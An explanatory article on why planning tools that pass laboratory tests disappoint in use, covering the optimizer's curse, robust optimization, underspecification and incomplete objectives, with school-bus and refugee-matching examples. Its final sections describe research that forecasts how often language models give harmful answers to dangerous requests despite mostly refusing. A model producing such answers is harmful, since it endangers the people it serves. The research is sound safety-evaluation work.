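# From Laboratory Test to Real Site: Why AI Planning Tools Fail in Use and Why Some Ethical Problems Appear Only at Scale

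## What a laboratory test of a planning tool includes and leaves out

An automated planning tool is software that proposes a plan by searching for the option that scores best on a stated goal. The plan may be a set of bus routes, a timetable for traffic lights, a list of sites for new clinics or a division of aid between villages. Most large school districts use such software to develop and maintain their bus routes, according to *Planning for Safety*, a guide from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Building an O.R. framework to drive school district policies* (2022), an article from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), counts more than 100 papers on school bus routing over 60 years. It describes implementations from academic partnerships as "still rare".

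Developers and buyers usually judge a tool first by a laboratory test, meaning any test without real consequences for people or places. The field is where staff carry out the plan and people live with its results. A tool that does well in the laboratory does not always do well in the field, and some harms appear only once a great many people use a tool. This is partly because of what a laboratory test includes.

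### The four parts of a planning tool

The objective is the quantity the tool must make as large or small as possible. Constraints are conditions that every acceptable plan must meet, such as a maximum ride time. Parameters are numbers the tool takes as given, such as how many seconds a bus spends at a stop. Data are the records the tool works on, such as pupils' addresses, a road map and past travel times.

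People choose all four, and the choices matter. In *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling*, Hegde and Vaze (2025) used students' total commute time as the objective, held the number of buses fixed, and applied the model to two rural districts in New England. Most earlier studies of buses that carry pupils from several schools had minimised the number of buses, or a cost that included it. Hegde and Vaze point out that in a rural district with a small fleet, losing a single bus could lengthen children's rides considerably. Under the older objective, removing that bus would still count as an improvement.

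Adding one constraint can also change a plan substantially. With no limit on ride time, *SCDA* (2017), a method for routing the buses of several schools together, kept many trips under 40 minutes, but not all. Adding a limit brought the longest trips below 40 minutes and increased the fleet to 50 buses. There is no single correct limit. *School bus routing by maximizing trip compatibility* (2017) mentions an earlier study that allowed 45 minutes and another that allowed 75.

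### One bus and two schools

A small invented example shows how the parts fit together. School A starts at 7:40 and school B at 8:10, and each has its own bus. A planner asks for the smallest number of buses that brings every child to school by the bell. The second run, from the gate of school A round the stops to the gate of school B, takes 25 minutes. A bus that unloads at school A at 7:40 therefore reaches school B at 8:05:

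$$\text{slack} = (8{:}10 - 7{:}40) - 25\ \text{min} = 5\ \text{min}$$

On paper one bus replaces two, with five minutes to spare. If the bus loses six minutes on the second run, it arrives at 8:11 and everyone on board is late for school B. Six minutes is not much. Ten stops that each take 36 seconds longer than the planner assumed are enough. If the delay comes on the first run, the pupils of both schools are late, whereas with two buses the trouble would have stayed at school A. (Louisville, Kentucky, had a real bus failure in 2023, on a far larger scale.)

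The slack also depends on what "on time" means. Some models require the bus to arrive 5 to 25 minutes before school starts. Applying that rule only at school B removes the five minutes of slack. Applying it at school A as well restores the slack, because the first run then has to end by 7:35, but every child at school A has to board five minutes earlier.

Douglas (2025) argues in *The Sub-Optimization of School Bus Routing* that spare minutes in a bus schedule are a reserve. Many districts make thousands of route changes between September and May, and they need some empty seats and unused minutes to absorb those changes without disrupting service. Douglas writes that people with a proper concern for public money often mistake this reserve for inefficiency. A tool that minimises the number of buses will also remove the reserve unless somebody has entered it as a constraint.

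The example leaves out much that a transport office must consider, such as limits on drivers' hours. Under rules from the Colorado Department of Education (2024), no one may drive a school vehicle after 10 hours of driving or 14 hours on duty until they have had 10 hours off. Work for other employers counts as time on duty, so a driver with a second job may reach the limit even though the route file includes only a couple of hours of driving.

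Pupils who eat breakfast at school also have no time for it at school A, where the bus arrives with the bell, and have five minutes at school B. This problem is common, though buses may not always be the cause. In a survey of 1,097 middle and high school students in eight US states, 31% said they arrived too late for breakfast served before school, according to the Nutrition Policy Institute's *New research shows alternative breakfast models are associated with greater school breakfast*.

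A child in a wheelchair needs a bus with a lift and time to board, and the boarding time alone could use up most of the slack. NHTSA notes that many pupils with disabilities have an individual transport plan, and the bus may have to stop at the end of their driveway. The general rules for placing stops don't apply in that case.

Finally, the test leaves out roads without a safe crossing. Colorado does not let pupils cross a road with three or more lanes in either direction to reach their bus. A rule like this can change the order of the stops. In NHTSA's illustration, the most efficient route visits three stops in sequence, but the safe route visits the third before the second so that the bus approaches the second stop on the correct side of the road. The two-school plan has no time for this longer route. Crashes connected with school transport killed 89 school-age pedestrians in the United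 States from 2010 to 2020, according to NHTSA's *Why Safe School Bus Stops and Routes Matter*. After a 2018 crash in Rochester, Indiana, federal investigators listed flaws in how routes and stops were chosen among the safety issues.

A good transport office knows all of these items, and a planner could add them to the model. The difficulty is that the calculation still runs when they are left out.

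### From toy case to full use

The two-school sum is a toy case, a simplified problem used to develop or demonstrate a method, and only its logic is real. This simplicity is useful because it lets a programmer see at once whether the method works. *The Open Motion Planning Library 2.0* (2026), which describes a software library for planning the movements of robots, recommends simplified settings such as a single point moving in two dimensions because they make testing easy. The same code can then run without changes in a realistic environment, although that environment differs from the one in which it was tested.

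A simulation replaces the site with a computer model. For the two schools, the model might move the bus across a digital map, draw delays at random and use a rule to choose between bus and car for each simulated parent. The test now includes terrain and traffic, as the modeller has represented them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed scoring method that lets researchers compare tools. The wording of the problems matters most for language-model agents, which turn a written description into a mathematical model and solve it. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for using textbook phrases such as "minimize the total weighted tardiness". An agent can match the phrase to a familiar type of problem without understanding what the business needs. With only a single score, researchers can also miss a wrong mathematical model that reaches a reasonable figure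 by coincidence.

The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports best scores of 97.3% on a set of simple textbook problems, 57% on a set from industry and 31.1% on retail problems with several interlocking constraints. It also reports error rates of 15 to 54% in the benchmarks' own answers, with the highest rate in the industrial set. The retail score is the most reliable because people checked those answers by hand. Newer models may well score higher.

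A replay of past data runs the tool on records from a real place and compares its plan with what the place actually did. Hegde and Vaze obtained their main result this way, finding commute times 22 to 25% shorter than under the existing routes. The districts and their existing routes were real, but the saving was computed, and no bus drove the new routes. Hegde and Vaze also modelled how families would respond to shorter rides. They estimated that the buses could carry 14 to 15% more students and that congestion near the schools would fall by 10 to 13%. These estimates come from a simulation that builds on the replay, and they depend on how well the model captures parents' choices.

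A pilot puts the plan into practice for a limited area, group or period, and full use extends the plan to everyone it is meant for. The table shows what each step adds.

| Step | Terrain | Staff | Other road users | People affected | Law on the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy case | invented | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Simulation | modelled | modelled or absent | modelled | modelled | only as constraints |
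| Benchmark | invented or recorded | usually absent | invented or recorded | invented or recorded | only as constraints |
| Replay of past data | recorded | recorded in part | recorded | recorded, unable to react | only as constraints |
| Pilot | real | real | real, little changed by the plan | a limited group | in force, sometimes with exemptions |
| Full use | real | real | real, and may adapt to the plan | everyone the plan covers | fully in force |

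Regulators make similar distinctions. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), classifies a federal use of AI as "pre-deployment" while an agency develops or acquires it, as a pilot once the agency deploys it in a limited capacity, and as operational once it supports the agency's work. OMB's April 2025 memorandum on federal AI exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses, those that significantly affect people's rights or safety, if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and a senior official certifies it. People should also be able to opt in and out where possible.

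The European Union's AI Act exempts research and testing before market release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Under *Article 60*, a provider that tests a high-risk system at a real site needs a written plan covering the place, the population, the duration and the monitoring. The provider must also report any serious incident, and suspend or end the test if it cannot mitigate the problem at once. Much of the law therefore starts to apply when the people it protects become involved, and a tool may reach that point with an excellent record from tests that included neither those people nor those legal requirements.

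### Poor computation and incomplete goals

A planning tool can disappoint because it computes badly. It may miss a better plan or break one of its own constraints. Laboratory tests are good at catching this. *From Intents to Algorithms* (2026), which concerns algorithms that a language model writes for transport networks, measures the shortfall as

$$\text{Gap} = \frac{J^{\star} - J}{\max(|J^{\star}|,\ \epsilon)}$$

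where $J^{\star}$ is the best possible value of the objective, $J$ is the value that the algorithm's plan achieves, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A gap of 0.1 means that the plan falls ten per cent short of the best one. The measure is strict. Where the exact solver cannot prove that it has found the optimum, the researchers leave the case out of the comparison.

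A tool can also compute well towards an incomplete goal. In the two-school example, one bus is enough, so software that proposes two has computed badly. A plan with one bus has a gap of zero, but the child in the wheelchair still cannot board. A better algorithm would not fix this, and the test cannot detect it, because the test scores the plan with the same objective that the planner left incomplete. A wrong parameter is hard to find for the same reason. If the second run takes 31 minutes but both the software and the test assume 25, the plan will pass.

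People who run services know from experience that a planning tool's goal can be incomplete. Tyler Maybee, a transport manager at Denver Public Schools, told INFORMS that the optimal solution often ignores the needs of individual schools and the priorities of their leaders. He said that "once one piece is changed, the solution has the potential to unravel quickly" if nobody manages it well. He added that administrators and parents will accept known inefficiencies and higher costs for the sake of students' education. A tool that minimises cost would treat those inefficiencies as errors in the existing plan.

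Planning tools work in very different ways, but all of them can produce an excellent plan for a problem that differs from the one at the site. The school bus models of Hegde and Vaze and of *SCDA* use classical optimization, in which people write the objective and constraints as equations and an algorithm searches for the best solution. Machine-learning tools estimate some of the inputs, such as travel times or demand, from past data, or learn a planning rule by trial and error. Language-model agents may write the equations themselves, and can introduce their own omissions when they translate a request into mathematics. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a related "evaluation gap" in general-purpose AI between results in tests before release and usefulness or risk in the real world.

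### What counts as an ethical problem

Every transport plan burdens somebody, and a burden such as a longer ride is not wrong in itself. Here, a burden counts as an ethical problem when the people who bear it did not agree to it or have no working way to object, or when nobody is accountable for it. The questions to ask about any plan are therefore who bears the burden, who agreed to it, who can object, and who is accountable for the result.

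In the two-school example, the district saves the cost of a bus, while pupils at school B bear most of the risk of being late. Such burdens may fall unevenly. Hegde and Vaze cite research finding that students with long bus rides tended to skip breakfast and reported lower grades, and that long commutes weighed more heavily on lower-income households. A replay of past data can reveal such a pattern before launch if someone breaks the results down by school or income, but an average ride time will hide it.

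A laboratory test shows much less about whether the people affected agree to a plan. The school board may have approved the plan on the families' behalf, but a child whose household has no car cannot opt out of the only bus. NHTSA advises districts to set out a procedure for parents to have a stop evaluated. Some districts require forms and others only a phone call. Such a procedure can get a stop moved, but it doesn't change the decision to minimise buses, which may be why the stop is there.

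According to NHTSA, the school district is responsible for safe stops and routes, while parents and students are responsible for getting to the stop and waiting there safely. One district in Washington State tells parents that they are responsible for their children until the children board the bus. If software moves a stop to the far side of a busy road, part of the risk shifts from the district to the family, although NHTSA says the district must still consider the walk to the stop.

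For high-impact AI in full use, OMB requires federal agencies to test before deployment, take public feedback, and offer human review and an appeal where appropriate. A named individual must also sign to accept the risk. These requirements do not apply to school districts. They also do not cover systems that follow only rules written by people, which OMB's definition of AI excludes. A classical route optimizer arguably falls outside that definition, even if it would produce the same bus routes as a system the definition covers.

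## Theory: why the best plan in a model disappoints at the site

A tool's best plan may do worse at the site than in the model, even if the tool uses unbiased estimates and a correct algorithm. Researchers have described four mechanisms for this. Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value favours plans whose value was overestimated, which is called the optimizer's curse. Optimal plans tend to use up every margin the constraints allow, so small errors can make them unworkable. The cases that come up in use may differ from the cases the model was trained on. Optimization also sacrifices anything valuable that the objective leaves out, if that improves the score.

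### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a district runs 200 buses and its software compares 100 alternative plans. Every plan would actually need 200 buses too, so none would save anything, but the software has only estimates. Each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 buses, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 5 buses of the true number. The errors average out to zero, so the estimates are unbiased. But the software picks the plan with the lowest estimate, and that estimate is probably well below 200.

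The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, if the errors follow the normal bell curve:

$$2.5 \times 5\ \text{buses} = 12.5\ \text{buses}$$

The winning plan seems to need 187 or 188 buses. When the district puts it into practice, it needs 200.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They calculated the average disappointment for up to ten equally good options, and the same calculation extends to larger searches.

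| Plans compared | Expected largest error, in standard deviations | Buses "saved" that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 24.3 |

The false saving keeps growing, though slowly, as the tool searches more plans. A faster computer can search more of them and will usually find one that looks better, but part of the improvement may be error.

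The curse does not depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $V_i$ be the estimated saving of plan $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true saving. Let $i^*$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $i'$ the plan that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_{i'} \;\ge\; V_{i'} - \mu_{i'}$$

The first step holds because no plan truly saves more than $i'$, and the second holds because no plan has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the disappointment, which is the left-hand side, cannot be negative on average.

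Expected disappointment is greatest when the plans are equally good, because when they differ, the best one is more likely to be chosen on merit. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, down from 0.85 for three equally good options. Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.22 instead of 0.54, and in a 2007 correction they traced the mistake to their simulation. The curse therefore weakens more slowly, as the differences between plans grow, than their article suggested.

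Shared errors also weaken the curse. If the software underestimates boarding times equally in every plan, the mistake gives no plan an advantage. Bus plans for one district share a road map and many parameters, so 12.5 buses is probably too high for a real search over 100 plans. But the shared error still makes all the plans look too good.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the planner expected beforehand. If true savings and errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

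$$\hat{\mu}_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V_i - m)$$

Here $m$ is the saving the planner expects from a typical plan, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true savings across plans, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. In the example, the plans' true savings do not differ, so $\tau$ is zero and every corrected saving is zero. If true savings instead vary with a standard deviation of 5 buses around an average of zero, the best of 100 plans will appear to save about 18 buses. The formula cuts this to 9, which is what the district should expect.

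The correction can also change which plan is best. With $\tau$ still at 5, one plan's estimated saving of 12 buses, with an error of 10, shrinks to 2.4, while another plan's estimate of 9, with an error of 3, shrinks to 6.6. The second plan is the better choice, although its raw estimate is lower.

Ben-Haim objects that this remedy requires somebody to supply the prior expectations. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta (2026) use data from the company's experiments to decide how far to shrink each new result, and report less bias than with existing methods. This approach needs the kind of records that a company has when it experiments constantly. A school district redrawing its whole network for the first time lacks them, although its software supplier might have them.

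### A dispute over refugee placement

The curse is most harmful when researchers score a plan with the same model that chose it. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers published in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. In 53 of these, the evaluation used the same kind of model as the optimization, and in 35 it used exactly the same model.

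To see how large the false gains could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee matching. In real refugee matching, an algorithm predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then searches for the assignment with the highest expected employment. In the simulation, that chance depended on the person and on the location, but not on the combination of the two, so with every location full, no assignment could raise overall employment. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place 1,000 more across 43 locations. Using the standard evaluation method, they estimated an employment gain of around 60%, all of it false. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22 to 75%.

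This shows that the method yields large reported gains even when no gains are possible, but as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, the published gains could still be real.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, responded with real data from Global Refuge, a US resettlement agency. Several of them had helped to propose the matching algorithm in 2018. One of their checks, inverse probability weighting, uses no predictions of employment. It looks only at refugees whom the agency happened to send to the location the algorithm would have chosen, and counts how many found work:

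$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,A_i = g_i} Y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i:\,A_i = g_i} 1/\pi_i}$$

$A_i$ is the refugee's actual location, $g_i$ is the algorithm's choice, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the refugee found work and 0 otherwise. $\pi_i$ is the probability that the agency would send the refugee to that location. Dividing by $\pi_i$ gives more weight to refugees in rarely used locations, who would otherwise count for too little.

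In the data from the 2018 study, 33.7% of refugees had found work. The original method predicted that the algorithm would raise that share by 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave 14.2, and two methods that combine weighting with predictions gave 9.6 and 10.8. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the curse did not produce the original result. They suggest that their prediction models already pulled extreme estimates towards the average, much as the Bayesian correction does.

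The model-free check is imprecise because few refugees happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 28.8. On a second dataset covering 2016, the model predicted a gain of 8.4 points, while the weighting method gave an estimate of 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. Most estimates across the study's many variants are statistically significant, so a real gain looks likely. Its size is much less certain, and the intervals are wide enough to allow for a substantial overestimate.

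### Plans at the edge of their constraints

The single bus in the two-school example had five minutes to spare only by chance. If the second run had taken 30 minutes instead of 25, a one-bus plan would still have been feasible in the model, but the bus would have had no time to spare.

When a plan meets a constraint with no slack, a small error in the constraint's parameters can make the plan violate it. If the error is equally likely to go either way, this happens half the time. With ten such constraints and independent errors, the plan has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of satisfying all ten.

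Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how small data errors affect optimal plans. They used 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs, which are optimization problems whose objective and constraints are weighted sums. They solved each problem, then changed the uncertain weights at random by up to 0.01%, leaving the numbers that were probably exact unchanged. In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal plan then missed at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required amount.

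Such a small error can matter so much because large quantities may nearly cancel out. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, print one constraint from a NETLIB problem called PILOT4, which requires a total of at least 23.4. In the optimal plan, that total is the difference between two much larger numbers:

$$104{,}958.3 - 104{,}934.9 = 23.4$$

The second number depends on uncertain weights. If the weights are wrong by 0.1%, it can change by 104.9, about four and a half times the required total. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the average shortfall was 125% of the required total.

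Most of the 90 problems did not fail this badly, and bus timetables rarely depend on such a near-cancellation. But the parameters of a bus timetable are far less exact. If a planner allows one minute for a stop that takes 96 seconds, the error is 60%.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, designed a bracket of thin bars to be as stiff as possible under one particular load. They then applied a different load, one hundredth as large. The bracket's compliance, a measure of how much it gives, was 17 times as high as under the load it was designed for. The optimizer had placed the material to resist the original load, and its objective did not account for any other.

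### Robust optimization and its price

Robust optimization deals with this problem by asking for a plan that works for a whole range of possible data:

$$\min_x\; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b \ \text{ for every } (A,b) \in \mathcal{U}$$

The plan is $x$, its cost is $c^\top x$, and $A$ and $b$ contain the numbers in the constraints. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains all the values of these numbers that the planner wants to guard against. For linear programs with reasonably simple uncertainty sets, a computer can still solve the problem efficiently.

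The protection sometimes sacrifices almost no performance. The robust version of the bracket was only 0.2% more compliant than the original under the main load. Across the range of loads that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski considered, its compliance never rose above 1.003, while the original design's exceeded 3,360. For the NETLIB problems, protection against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1%.

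Robust designs can also score much worse on paper. In an antenna design problem, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski minimised the signal sent in unwanted directions, so lower scores were better. The ordinary optimum scored 0.018, and two robust designs scored 0.065 and 0.110. When the researchers added manufacturing errors of up to 0.1%, the robust designs' scores barely changed, but the ordinary design scored 97 at best, so its original score was not achievable with real parts.

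Planners can also choose how much protection to build into a plan. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim let the planner set how many numbers in each constraint may take their worst values at once. Suppose each of ten stops on the second school run may take up to 36 seconds longer than planned. Protecting against delays at all ten stops requires six spare minutes, but only five are available, so the district must keep its second bus. Protecting against delays at any five stops requires three spare minutes, so one bus is enough.

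The smaller budget is sensible if delays at different stops are unrelated, but it fails if the stop-time parameter is too low, because then all the stops run late together. This kind of setting was at issue in Louisville in 2023.

A guarantee that holds most of the time also suits some services better than others. Ben-Tal and colleagues contrast a call centre, where keeping the share of dissatisfied callers small is a meaningful standard, with a pension fund, which each person goes through only once. A school run is closer to the call centre, since a family can judge over a year how often the bus is late, while the siting of a clinic is closer to the pension fund. In either case, robust optimization gives no guarantee against errors outside the uncertainty set, and somebody has to decide how large that set should be.

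### Distribution shift and underspecification

Many tools estimate some of their inputs with models trained on past records. The cases a model is used on may differ from those it was built on, a difference called distribution shift. For example, a travel-time model built in one city may be used in another with steeper roads or heavier snow. Researchers who retest finished models at new sites have measured the resulting loss of accuracy.

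Shift can also happen when a tool stays at the same site. If the tool sends buses down streets that no school bus has used at 7:30 in the morning, the records contain little about how long those runs will take. The better the new plan looks compared with the old one, the more it may depend on predictions that nobody has checked.

A good test score does not rule this out, because several models may fit the same records equally well but differ in their predictions for other cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They showed that models with equivalent scores on held-out test data could behave very differently in use.

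Bastani and colleagues have since worked out what underspecification can do to a plan. Imagine an agency that has sent almost all refugees to town B and very few to town A. Each refugee has a score $x$ for personal characteristics that help in finding work, with an average of zero. In truth only $x$ matters, the town makes no difference, and the outcome is $bx$. The analyst doesn't know this and fits a model that allows $x$ to matter differently in the two towns:

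$$\hat{y} = \beta_2 x + \beta_3 x t, \qquad t = 1 \text{ in town B},\ t = 0 \text{ in town A}$$

For refugees in town B, the prediction is $(\beta_2 + \beta_3)x$. The records therefore show that the two coefficients add up to $b$, but give almost no information about how $b$ is divided between them. The true division is $b$ and 0, but an equal split fits the records from town B just as well, and ridge regression, a common technique for keeping coefficients small, produces the equal split.

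The two versions differ in their predictions for town A, where the second predicts $bx/2$. For a refugee with a score of −2, the second version predicts an outcome of $-b$ in town A and $-2b$ in town B. The tool therefore sends everyone with a negative score to town A and reports an average gain of about $0.2b$, although the true gain is zero.

The usual checks do not reveal the mistake. The model is accurate on new test records, since nearly all of those also come from town B. Judging the plan with a second model trained on separate data does not help either, because ridge regression will divide $b$ in the same way again. This precaution would remove the optimizer's curse if the errors were purely random, but here the curse remains. Sending more refugees to town B would add records but not settle the question, because the agency needs records from town A.

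A model with the wrong shape can mislead a planner even with unlimited data. In another example from Bastani and colleagues, the benefit of an action rises steadily until the action reaches a certain level and then collapses. A bus timetable could behave this way, since using each bus more helps until there is no time left to absorb a delay. Suppose the benefit climbs to 100 when the timetable is 99% full and drops to zero at 100%. A straight line fitted to evenly spread data has a typical error of only about 6 points, but it predicts a benefit of 99.5 for a completely full timetable. The tool therefore chooses a full timetable, where the actual benefit is zero.

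Wrong predictions can leave people worse off than the old procedure did. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that existing matching algorithms may harm some groups of refugees in this way. It proposes making the smallest adjustment to the predictions that ensures the algorithm's plan for a past group would have done no worse than the agency's own placements. This guarantee covers only that past group, and later arrivals may differ from it.

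### Values missing from the objective

Even perfect predictions do not help with something the objective leaves out. Suppose a district has ten spare bus-hours a day. It can spend $x$ hours on shortening rides and $y$ hours on safer boarding, for example by stopping on the correct side of the road and allowing time for wheelchair lifts. The first hours spent on either purpose do the most good, so the total benefit is

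$$U = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y = 10$$

The tool's objective is ride time alone, so its score is $\sqrt{x}$.

| Hours on shorter rides ($x$) | Hours on safer boarding ($y$) | Tool's score | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the district starts with one hour on shorter rides, following the tool's advice at first raises both the score and the total benefit. After the halfway point, the score keeps rising but the total benefit falls. The tool's final plan has the highest score in the table and the lowest total benefit. A district that piloted only a modest change could reasonably conclude that the tool worked, and then do harm by adopting the final plan.

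*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general version of this result. Suppose an objective always rises with the attributes it includes but leaves out at least one other. If the optimization settles on a final state, the omitted attributes end up at their minimum. The proof depends on the attributes competing for the same resources. Where they do not, an omission may be harmless. For example, a tool that shortens bus routes to save fuel will often reduce exhaust fumes too, even if its objective leaves them out.

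Planners often leave out what they cannot easily measure. Bastani and colleagues note that many resettlement agencies record whether refugees have work after 90 days because few other outcomes are easy to track in the short run. This affects what a matching tool can aim for. Strasser Ceballos and Kern (2025) used German survey data to simulate GeoMatch, a matching tool from Bansak's research group that optimizes economic integration. The gains were substantially different when they made social integration the goal, so this central result depends on a choice the designers make before any optimization begins. The simulation does not show that GeoMatch harms refugees' social lives.

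A constraint can recover much of the lost benefit. If the district in the example requires at least three hours for safer boarding, the tool chooses $x = 7$ and $y = 3$, and the total benefit is 4.38, close to the best possible 4.47. To set this constraint, the planner needs to know only that safe boarding needs some protection, not its exact value.

### What better data can cure

More data of the same kind help most against the optimizer's curse, as long as the errors are random. Collecting four times as many independent observations typically halves the standard deviation of an estimate. In the example with 100 plans, this would cut the false saving from 12.5 buses to about 6. More data would not remove systematic errors, such as those of the straight line fitted to the bus timetable.

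Better measurement also makes plans at the edge of their constraints safer, but only up to a point. Errors of one part in ten thousand made some of the NETLIB plans fail, and no transport office will measure boarding times that precisely. Drivers also cannot follow a timetable to the second, so some error would remain even with perfect measurement. Plans therefore still need a margin, and a tool with more exact data will use up any margin the planner has not protected.

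Correcting distribution shift and underspecification requires different data, which may be expensive or ethically difficult to collect. The agency in the two-town example would have to place more people in town A without knowing whether they would do well there. For a bus network, a few trial runs on the new streets before the start of term may be enough.

Data alone cannot correct a model that leaves out something people value. A district may learn of a danger from records of near misses at bus stops, but those records will not affect the tool's plan until somebody adds safety to the objective or the constraints. The district and the families it serves should decide how much extra ride time to accept for safer boarding.

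## Theory: why some harms appear only when a tool is widely used

The mechanisms described so far can spoil a plan for a single school on its first day. Other harms appear only after many people start using a tool, even if a small trial went well, for three reasons. A harm may be so rare that a small test probably won't include a case. It may not exist until the tool has many users, as when a shortcut becomes slow because everyone takes it. Or it may have been there from the start, but nobody measured it.

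These harms differ in how the rate of harm per user changes as use grows. A rare harm occurs at the same low rate in the trial and in full use, so only the total rises. When scale creates the harm, the rate itself rises. An unmeasured harm may occur at a high rate from the first day without appearing in the records.

### Harms too rare for a small test

Suppose that under a new routing plan, drivers leave a child at the wrong stop once in every 10,000 trips. A pilot follows 50 children on two trips a day for ten school days, which makes 1,000 trips. If $p$ is the chance of the harm on one trip, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ trips is

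$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The pilot has about a 10% chance of recording a case, so roughly nine such pilots in ten would record none. A district that carries 2,800 children for a school year of 180 days makes about a million trips, so it should expect about 100 cases, even though the risk per trip is no higher than in the pilot.

The same formula shows how little a clean record proves. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no case satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, taking logarithms gives

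$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, after 1,000 trips without a case, the district can be 95% confident only that the actual rate is below 3 in 1,000. A rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 3,000 cases in a million trips. The pilot would need about 30,000 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case at the actual rate.

The calculation assumes that every trip is an independent draw. If the danger comes from the stop itself, for example because it lies just after a blind bend, then 1,000 trips from ten stops test only ten stops. Even if the district chose those ten at random and found all of them safe, up to 26% of its stops could still be dangerous. Adding more stops to the pilot would help much more than adding more days.

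Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment, because so many people use these models.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn something from a test in which nothing went wrong. A language model's answers are partly random, so a dangerous request may get a refusal on most attempts and a harmful answer on a few. Instead of recording only whether the model refused, the researchers estimated each request's probability $p_i$ of producing the harmful answer. The chance of at least one harmful answer to $n$ requests is then

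$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

which is the earlier formula if every request has the same probability. The total can be high even when no single request is likely to succeed.

Much of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, which a small test tends to miss. Jones and colleagues converted each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, because the highest scores then fall roughly on a straight line:

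$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of requests that score above $\psi$. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to the size of the deployment.

In an invented test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest probability is 1 in a million, or $10^{-6}$, and the highest is 1 in 10,000, or $10^{-4}$. Moving from the top hundredth of requests to the top thousandth therefore cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, each further factor of ten cuts it by a third again. The worst of 10,000 requests should then have a probability of about $10^{-2.67}$, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

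In the main experiments, another language model wrote about 100,000 requests for information on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. Across all their forecasts of the risk from the worst request, they came that close 72% of the time. They underestimated that risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve underestimated it in 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin and could be the difference between 10 injured children and 100, but such a forecast is still far more useful than a count of zero.

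The forecasts assume that the test and the deployment contain the same kinds of request and differ only in the number of requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, because attackers adapt their requests to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it. They simulated all their deployments.

Later results are mixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts after randomly assigning 30% of 7,725 harmful queries to the test and 70% to the simulated deployment. This was a fairly easy task because the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test, and the two sets contained similar queries. There were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 original queries, so a random split would put versions of nearly every original in both sets.

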